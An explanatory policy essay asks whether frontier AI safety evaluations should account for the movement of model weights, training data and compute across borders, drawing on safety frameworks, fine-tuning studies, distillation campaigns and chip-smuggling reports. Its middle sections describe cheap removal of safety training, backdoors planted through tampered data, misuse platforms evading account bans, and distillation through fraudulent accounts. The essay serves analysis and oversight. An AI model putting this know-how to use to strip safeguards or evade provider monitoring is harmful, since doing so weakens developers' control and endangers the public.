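# Should safety evaluations of frontier AI cover the movement of model weights, training data and compute across borders?

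## What is a frontier AI safety evaluation, and what moves across borders?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. General-purpose means that it can write, program, analyse and plan across many subjects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers run these evaluations on frontier models before release, and so do some outside bodies, including government institutes in Britain and the United States.

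A model is also a set of files stored on particular machines, in particular countries, under the control of particular companies, and all of this can change after testing. A developer may copy the model to a data centre abroad, give it to a foreign customer, or publish it for anyone to download. Few authors have asked directly whether safety evaluations should take account of such movement, and the answer depends a good deal on what one means by an evaluation.

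### Evaluation, risk assessment, audit and safety case

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of practice, describes evaluations as structured tests of a model's capabilities in a given domain. Developers care most about help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Testers may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. They may look for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck to serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or they may have novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

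A score of this kind applies to a set of weights and the software around them. If the same model runs with the same instructions, tools and filters in Frankfurt instead of Virginia, the score should be the same.

A risk assessment is the wider judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of the two. The assessment concerns harm in the world, and the model is only one cause of that harm. Evaluation results are one input, but the assessor also has to judge who could get hold of the model, what they would want from it and what obstacles they would face. Transferring the model can change those judgements even if every test score stays the same.

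Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, evaluation and auditing, which people often confuse. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing properties of a system or of the company behind it, which is broader than the model tests described above. In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records and technology to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the company as a whole, including how much computing hardware it has, how secure that hardware is and what the company uses it for. An auditor who examines only the flagship product could reach the wrong conclusions about the company. In one of their examples, a developer may have transferred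 custom weights to a data centre that a customer controls, and an audit of the public product would miss them. Such a transfer could take place within one country or across a border.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. The practice comes from safety engineering; Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep the document up to date from the start of development to decommissioning. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components:

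- objectives, which state what "safe enough" means;
- arguments that the system meets them;
- evidence for the arguments;
- the scope within which the whole thing holds.

Their illustrative sketch sets the objective as keeping the annual probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. Its scope includes the online interface through which anyone with a free account can use the model, and a monitoring system that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff.

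That last component matters most for the question of movement. Buhl and colleagues treat who can access the model, and in what ways, as key elements of its operational context. If the developer in their sketch gave a customer a copy to run on its own servers, people would no longer use that copy through the online interface or under the staff's monitoring, so the argument would not cover it. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. But of the four instruments, only the safety case has an ordinary definition that could already accommodate location and control.

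### Weights, training data and compute

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. There are billions of them, and they let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Whoever holds them can also alter the model, for instance by training it further on harmful examples until its safeguards stop working. Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learns. The finished model runs without it, but it may be valuable to anyone who wants to build or adapt another model. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train or run a model, or the amount of calculation that hardware performs.

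Model weights, training data and compute can all be outside the developer's home country. The location of compute tends to determine where the other two go, because chips need a model's weights to run it and data to train one. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, but limits on grid capacity and permits are tightening there while Gulf states offer energy and capital. The same study, *The Compute Coalition*, includes a model of data centre profitability in which the speed of getting electricity outweighs both energy prices and tax incentives. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build abroad that is unrelated to safety.

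Many governments want data centres within their own borders, but few have many. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a University of Oxford study that found AI data centres in only 33 countries, with most of the capacity in a handful of them. Ownership is even more concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

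Governments other than the host country's may also have a claim on a data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment value was 56%. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. The paper also argues that the country where a data centre stands, the country where its operator is headquartered and the country whose citizens' data it holds can each claim jurisdiction over it. Whether any of these claims amounts to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

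### The kinds of movement

It therefore makes sense to define cross-border movement broadly, as any transfer of weights, training data or compute, or of control over them, from one jurisdiction to another. Such movement takes eight main forms.

| Movement | What crosses the border | Who can use it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to a foreign data centre | A copy of the weights | The developer, and anyone who gains access to the machines there |
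| Local deployment by a customer | A copy of the weights | The customer, on machines it controls |
| Open release | Any number of copies | Anyone who downloads them |
| Theft | A copy of the weights | The thief, and whoever the thief passes it to |
| Sale of the company | Control over all three; the assets may stay where they are | The new owner |
| Sending datasets | Training data | The recipient, to train or adapt a model |
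| Shipping chips | Hardware | Whoever installs it |
| Renting foreign chips remotely | The use of hardware that stays in place | The tenant, for as long as the contract lasts |

Weights and data are files, so moving them usually means copying them, and the original stays where it was. Open release is the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues call it irreversible because hosting sites can delete their own copies of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) but not the copies already on private machines. Theft could have much the same effect without the developer's consent. As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed, but Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

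A rack of chips, by contrast, is in one place at a time, weighs more than a tonne and has a serial number, but it can still end up somewhere it isn't allowed to be. In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters found loan documents that placed a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. No one may ship these chips to China without an American licence. The rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, then traced the serial number to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack there legally in late 2025, with export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai remained unexplained.

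A company can rent chips in another country without moving any hardware across a border. The Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, in *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, relays a New York Times report that a regional cloud company ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba, with data travelling by fibre-optic cable through Singapore to China. The data centre's owner, YTL, denied involvement in any diversion of chips to Chinese customers and said that it supplies space, electricity, cooling and connectivity, not computing. Outsiders generally have little means of checking such arrangements. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of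 capacity serves the Chinese market. Renting can also cause data or weights to move in the other direction, because a tenant has to send them to the foreign chips to train or run its own model there.

### Hosted access

Most users of the leading closed models never handle any of these assets. They have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model that stays on its provider's servers, and receive its answers. The difficulty, as Reddie (2026) puts it in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that access to capability crosses the border while possession of the technology stays at home.

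This became a practical dispute in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* quotes the letter's wording on export and transfer. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department eased the restriction on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations.

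Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is hard to decide whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. Users of Fable never see the model's weights, architecture or source code, so it is a stretch to say that the provider has released the technology. But a group of users can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, so enough access may partly transfer the model's capabilities. American export controls (laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons) don't settle whether access is an export.

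Evaluators can draw a practical line before the legal questions are settled, based on whether the provider keeps control of the model. A provider that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, fix a faulty safeguard for all users at once and close accounts. It can't reliably do any of this with a copy that someone else holds. Hosted access therefore falls outside the definition of cross-border movement given above, though it is a borderline case because users can distil the model by training another one on its outputs.

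### Scope, and two ways of counting risk

The scope of an assessment is what it includes and leaves out. Its designer has to choose which assets, risks, actors, places and stages of the model's life to examine. Reasonable people choose differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) leaves out military uses. Buhl and colleagues cover only catastrophic risks and the American, British and European settings. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability testing but not monitoring for harm after deployment.

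The choices also interact. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors not to overlook weights in a customer's data centre, but their proposal covers audits of model developers, not of companies that only deploy models. The customer's copy is therefore in scope as part of the developer's portfolio, but the customer may not be. As for stages, an assessor can name in advance a re-evaluation trigger, which is an event, such as a transfer to a new site, after which someone must redo the earlier assessment.

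Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, usually the models and other technologies that people already have. A developer that publishes the weights of a model only slightly more capable than those already available can honestly report a small marginal risk.

Cumulative risk is the total risk from many models, copies, releases or uses. Bengio and colleagues point out that small marginal increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over time, though it is hard to work out how to add them.

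An assessor might examine a model's weights on the developer's own servers and conclude that the risk is acceptable. If the developer then places an identical copy with a customer in another country, the capability scores stay the same, but the people who can alter the model, the guards on the building and the government that can demand access may all be different. Should the assessment's conclusion depend on where the weights, training data and compute are, and on who controls them?

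## How does moving weights, data or computing power change the risk?

Moving a model from Virginia to Frankfurt does not change what it can do, so any change in risk has to come from who controls the copy, what they can do to it and who else could get at it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call a model's surroundings its "deployment environment", which includes local rules, users, infrastructure and any oversight. They argue that changing this environment can considerably alter a model's risk while its capabilities stay the same. The framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models and so has a stake in how people judge open release.

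### Weights: the controls that stay behind

A provider that hosts a model can monitor use, close accounts, filter answers, cap the number of requests per account, and withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than the tests suggested. All of these controls run on the provider's servers, so they do not apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere.

How much control a developer loses depends on the kind of transfer. If it copies weights to a data centre it rents abroad and serves users from there, it can keep all of these controls. If it gives a customer a copy, the customer may run its own filters and logs, but the developer has to trust that it does and may have no way to switch the model off. Open release makes the loss permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing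 body.

Controls on hosted models can also be evaded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, access to the company's Claude models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. A safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Even so, hosting the model let Anthropic see and block the request and investigate the people behind it. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done this if the scientists had been running the model on their own machines.

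### How well do safeguards survive in someone else's hands?

Some safeguards move with the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and that training changes the weights themselves. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, which can undo the safeguards and has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) for under $200 of computing. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, and two studies from 2026 tested how well some of them work.

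*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Scores rise as a model gives more specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. For each pairing of model and attack, the team ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, they might have counted models that would agree to anything but were too damaged to help anyone.

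In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences hold when an attacker trains a model for longer. They built six defences into four models of seven or eight billion parameters, then trained each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the set at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale. At the highest learning rate, the six defended copies of one model, Llama 3.1, finished within 0.013 of an undefended copy.

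However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. Attackers still have the advantage of moving second. A developer must choose a defence before release, and someone who holds the weights can then study it and decide how long to train.

These models are much smaller than frontier models. Larger models cost more to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues think this confines the risk at the frontier mainly to well-resourced actors. Those actors may also gain more from removing safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which includes tests on Llama 3 models, reports that the difference between safeguarded and stripped versions often widens as models grow. Some recent open models have few safeguards to remove. AISI's testers met few refusals when they gave hacking tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek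 V4-Pro, two leading Chinese open-weight models.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data seems to protect it for longer than earlier defences did. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set and did no visible damage to unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers tested factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous expertise, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the models could give practical help with a weapon.

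Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also test how dangerous others could make the model by modifying it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, but it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that assessments of open releases should test the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

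This kind of test comes closest to making the location of the weights irrelevant if it shows that even the most capable plausible holder can't make the model dangerous. That conclusion can become outdated as training methods and chips improve, and both have improved since August 2025.

### Theft and legal demands at the new site

Each new site also gives outsiders another place to steal the weights from. The research organisation RAND proposed a scale for this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, which differ in the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

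1. amateurs;
2. professionals looking for easy targets;
3. organised cybercrime groups and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies;
5. operations to which those agencies give top priority.

Developers' own safety levels don't correspond directly to RAND's security levels. O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic activated its Safety Level 3 protocols for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but that level is on the company's own scale. A model is only as secure as the least secure site that holds a copy, so if a developer meets RAND's third level in Virginia but copies its model to a site at the second level, the model has second-level security.

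A small calculation shows how sites add up. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a thief has a 2% chance of stealing the weights from a well-guarded site in any one year. The chance that the site gets through the year safely is then 98%. If the developer keeps copies at four such sites, and what happens at one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all four get through safely is 0.98 multiplied by itself four times, or about 92.2%. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

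1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Now suppose that one of the four sites is weaker and has a 10% chance of theft:

1 − (0.98³ × 0.90) ≈ 15.3%

The relevant measure is the chance that at least one copy is stolen, because the copies are identical and a thief who has one gains little from a second. Going from one site to four raises that chance by about 5.8 percentage points, and making the fourth site weaker adds another 7.5. The results would be the same if all four sites were in Ohio. The border matters only if it helps explain why the fourth site is weaker, for instance because local staff are harder to vet or a hostile intelligence service operates nearby.

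The calculation assumes that thefts at different sites are independent, which is doubtful. The four sites may well run the same software, answer to the same administrators and attract the same attackers. If half of each site's 2% risk came from a single flaw shared by all four, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4.9% instead of 7.8%. In the extreme case, where any attack that succeeds at one site succeeds at all of them, the chance would be 2%.

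That holds only if each site's own risk stays the same, and connecting sites can raise it. If the weak site's administrators could log in to the other three, an intruder there could reach every copy, and the original site's risk would rise above 2%. An assessor therefore needs to know how the sites are connected as well as how many there are.

A government can also demand access. Strong security offers little protection against a lawful order to the people who control access, so a scale built around attackers is a poor guide to this risk. The developer can reduce its exposure by keeping encryption keys and administrator accounts in its home country, although the machines at the site still need usable weights to run the model. The operator's home country may keep legal authority over a data centre abroad, so a move can allow a second government to demand access while the first still can.

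### Training data: leaks and tampering

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, but like the unfiltered models, they performed well when given a passage that contained the answer to a question. An additional defence prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

The safety of a filtered model therefore depends partly on who has the material that its developer left out. One of the datasets the researchers used, a collection of about 24,000 biology documents, is available only to people who apply for access. If such a collection went to an organisation that already held the filtered weights, the two transfers together could undo the protection, even though neither looks especially dangerous by itself. However, O'Brien and colleagues say that a model that reads such material for someone probably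 adds little if that person could look it up directly.

Leaked personal data can harm the people it describes as soon as the wrong person opens the file, even if no one ever trains a model on it. Their legal protection may depend on which country the file is in.

Tampering is a third danger. Someone who handles a dataset on its way to a developer could slip a small amount of harmful material into it, or plant examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor. Hossain and colleagues include such attacks in their tests. Corrupted data affects the next model, or the next version of an existing one. Test results for models that have already finished training still stand.

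Data can also weaken a model's safeguards without anyone intending it. A company abroad might use harmless text to adapt a model to its own language or business. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the defences added after the main training quickly stopped working, but the models whose training data had been filtered were unaffected.

### Distillation: capability without the weights

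Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, while the original weights stay on the provider's servers. Developers disclosed a good deal about distillation in 2026.

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it caught the campaign in real time, and that such attempts came from companies and researchers all over the world.

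Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed eleven days later and named the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic attributed to them more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

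By September Anthropic's numbers were much larger, with more than 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July alone, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic named seven Chinese developers in all and said they had targeted its generally available models rather than the more restricted Mythos (The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*).

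Some of these campaigns also sent personal data across borders, in the opposite direction. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had forwarded customers' questions to Claude without their knowledge and presented the answers as the work of its own chatbot, Kimi. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that one question that reached Anthropic's servers this way came from a user with probable links to the Chinese military, who asked about the behaviour of a person whom hundreds of cameras had tracked in Chengdu. It also reports that traffic through DeepSeek included working login details for a Russian government database.

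The same month, three American security agencies made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, probably with their government's knowledge. China has rejected the American claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which also relays a claim that an American developer, Thinking Machines, used a Kimi model to generate some of its early training data.

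The accusations warrant caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and has long argued for tighter export controls. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Most importantly, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability the accused companies gained.

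Tests of Kimi K3 provide a partial check. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it with a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

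So if Moonshot did distil Fable 5, the process left out much of the frontier's hacking ability. Anthropic's safeguards may be one reason, since a model that refuses to help with hacking gives a distiller few answers to learn from. The American models were also tested with their external safeguards switched off, so the comparison measured abilities that ordinary users could not fully access.

Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. K3's safeguards did fail to stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, although this may only reflect how Moonshot chose to train it. Either way, K3's weights and behaviour differ from Fable 5's, so an evaluation of Fable 5 can't replace one of K3.

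### Compute: more training, more attempts, more copies

Chips are dangerous only with a model to run, so the risk from moving them depends on which weights the recipient has or can get. Every recipient can get the best open-weight models, which AISI measured in mid-2026 as four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A stolen copy of a closed model would therefore give someone with plenty of chips a lead of some months in hacking, and that lead would shrink as open models caught up.

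Extra compute makes it possible to keep training a model after its evaluation, and it can also improve the performance of the same weights. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more compute on each answer. An evaluation result therefore applies to the compute budget used in the test. AISI, for example, allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack. It thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because it didn't try special techniques to improve their performance.

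Third, more computing power allows more copies of a model to run at once. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts about 90%. One success in ten is weak evidence for a 10% success rate, however. Repeated failures would also set off alarms in most real networks, whereas the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert. But someone with enough chips could attack many different targets at once, and would need only a few to be badly defended.

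Money may not be much of an obstacle for an attacker. AISI puts the price of one 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is a weaker attacker than the others, but it can make about 70 attempts for the price of one by Opus. A hosting provider could notice the repeated attempts and cut the customer off, but someone who runs the weights privately can continue for as long as they have the hardware.

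Compute also matters for distillation. Anthropic argues that extracting and using a rival's answers on a large scale takes advanced chips, so limits on chip exports would slow distillers too. This argument suits the company's existing position on export controls, but its technical premise is reasonable because a distiller still has to train the new model.

### Location, holder or model?

Changing one thing at a time helps separate these risks. If a developer moves a model to its own data centre in another country and keeps the same staff, security and monitoring, the main change is which government can make demands. If the developer instead keeps the model on the same machines and sells control of it to another company, the government stays the same, but the new owner can remove the safeguards, end the monitoring or train the model further.

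| Risk | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| A government demands access | The country of the site, and the operator's home country |
| Theft | Security at each site, the number of sites and the connections between them |
| Removal of safeguards | The holder's intentions and resources, and how the developer trained the model |
| Loss of monitoring and recall | Who controls the copy |
| Corrupted training data | Who handled the data before training |
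| Distillation | Who can question the model, and how closely the provider watches them |
| Dangerous capability | The model, and the compute available to run it |

Only the first of these depends directly on the country. For theft, the country is one of several factors. Distillation hardly depends on where the weights are. Anthropic blocks access from China, but most of Moonshot's 5,380 fraudulent accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, according to The Free Press Journal.

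The categories can also overlap. A successful theft or a government order starts as a problem with the site but creates a new holder, who can do whatever any other holder can. Open release makes anyone a potential holder, so the location of the developer's own copy hardly matters afterwards.

Crossing a border is a rough indicator of risk, even when an assessor can detect it. A developer that moves its model to its own well-guarded site in an allied country may change the risk very little. If it gives a copy to a careless customer in the next town, it may lose every control it had over the model, and an assessor who looked only for border crossings would miss the transfer.

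## What do developers and outside evaluators include in their assessments?

Developers mostly decide what assessors look at, and whether anyone would notice that a model has gone to a careless customer or a data centre with weaker security depends on those decisions. Twelve developers have published a frontier safety framework, a company policy on catastrophic risks that explains which risks the company tests for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these frameworks, but the companies still write them.

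### How developers set the scope

A developer starts by choosing which kinds of harm to look for. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To join that list, a capability has to meet five criteria:

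- there is a plausible route from the capability to harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe;
- people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021;
- the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair.

These criteria cover only capabilities, so the location of a model's weights can't be a category of its own, however much it matters. The company can consider location only later, when it decides how to protect a model it has found to be dangerous.

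OpenAI also decides how severe a harm must be to count. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

The next part is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had begun introducing tighter security for such models, including stronger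 encryption of their weights, and it paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). So evaluations can already affect how a company guards its weights. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

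Developers also have to choose which version of a model to test, since they keep training models after release. Google does a full assessment before it first offers a new frontier model to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

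How much security a model needs depends on who is likely to try to steal it. For models that could help people make biological weapons, Google recommends a little more than the second of RAND's five security levels. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. Models that are good at hacking might interest well-funded states, but Google thinks that defenders could adapt to a theft and that higher security would probably hold back innovation too much.

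According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in May 2025 the company stopped requiring its Safety Level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working under a state's influence. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to obtain an unguarded model by bypassing its safeguards than through theft. That argument depends on who can reach the weights. If Anthropic placed a copy in another company's data centre, that company's technicians might be insiders too, and the estimate of how many insiders could steal the model would need updating.

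Developers judge the deployment setting mainly by its size. Google's assessors may consider that small, private deployments can pose much less risk than large or public ones. This makes sense for a model on Google's own servers, where fewer users means fewer people who might misuse it. But giving the weights to a single foreign customer is also a small, private deployment, and it removes controls that a large public service would keep.

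Finally, a framework needs rules about when to assess a model again. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that one in internal use poses significantly greater risks. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. For models subject to EU law, it also updates the report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because of further training, riskier uses of the model or serious incidents.

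OpenAI adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It therefore already treats a change in who can use a model as a reason to review it again. None of these companies names a transfer of the weights to a new site or holder as a trigger, although some of their general wording could cover one.

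### What the frameworks cover

The table compares the current frameworks of the three companies with the most capable public models. For OpenAI, it uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*. "Not stated" means that the document has no provision on the subject, though the company may address it elsewhere.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Covered | Covered, with levels based on RAND's | Covered |
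| Foreign sites | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training-data transfers | Not stated | Not stated, but may check data for tampering | Not stated, but protects data from unauthorised access |
| Rented compute | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but protects the buildings and machines that host its models |
| Internal use | Covered for models with significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Covered for high-risk uses | Covered in some cases |

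All three companies worry about theft, but none has a rule about where the weights may be. This is defensible, because a company that moved a model to a badly guarded building would probably break its existing rules. Google requires security measures for "the model weights", which most naturally means every copy it holds, whether in Iowa or Singapore. OpenAI defines the risks it assesses to include those from storing a model as well as from using it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the company's "models and actions", and Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards.

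This defence works well against theft from sites the developer controls. It works less well for a copy held by a customer, because the developer no longer applies the security measures. It hardly helps against a government's lawful order to hand over the weights.

The standards are also less strict than they appear. Google can accept a lower security level if other companies apply the same level to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's fourth security level for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. For its own models at that threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones.

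Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. If the company agreed to put its weights in a partner's data centre, the officer would be well placed to ask how the move affected the last risk assessment. The policy currently mentions export controls only as a possible reason to redact parts of a report.

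Chinese developers have published less. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), at the end of 2025 Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and MiniMax had not yet published the frameworks they promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. Z.AI has since worked with Concordia AI on the framework for open-weight models described earlier. That framework counts a model's surroundings as part of the risk, so it comes closer to addressing location than the American frameworks do. But it covers models that anyone can download, and their developers can't choose where the copies go.

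### Do developers explain what they leave out?

A company can have good reasons to leave something out of an assessment, but outsiders can only judge those reasons if the company gives them. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI checked whether companies do this as part of a wider study of all twelve published frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the whole process. Two researchers scored each framework on every criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and two more reviewed the scores.

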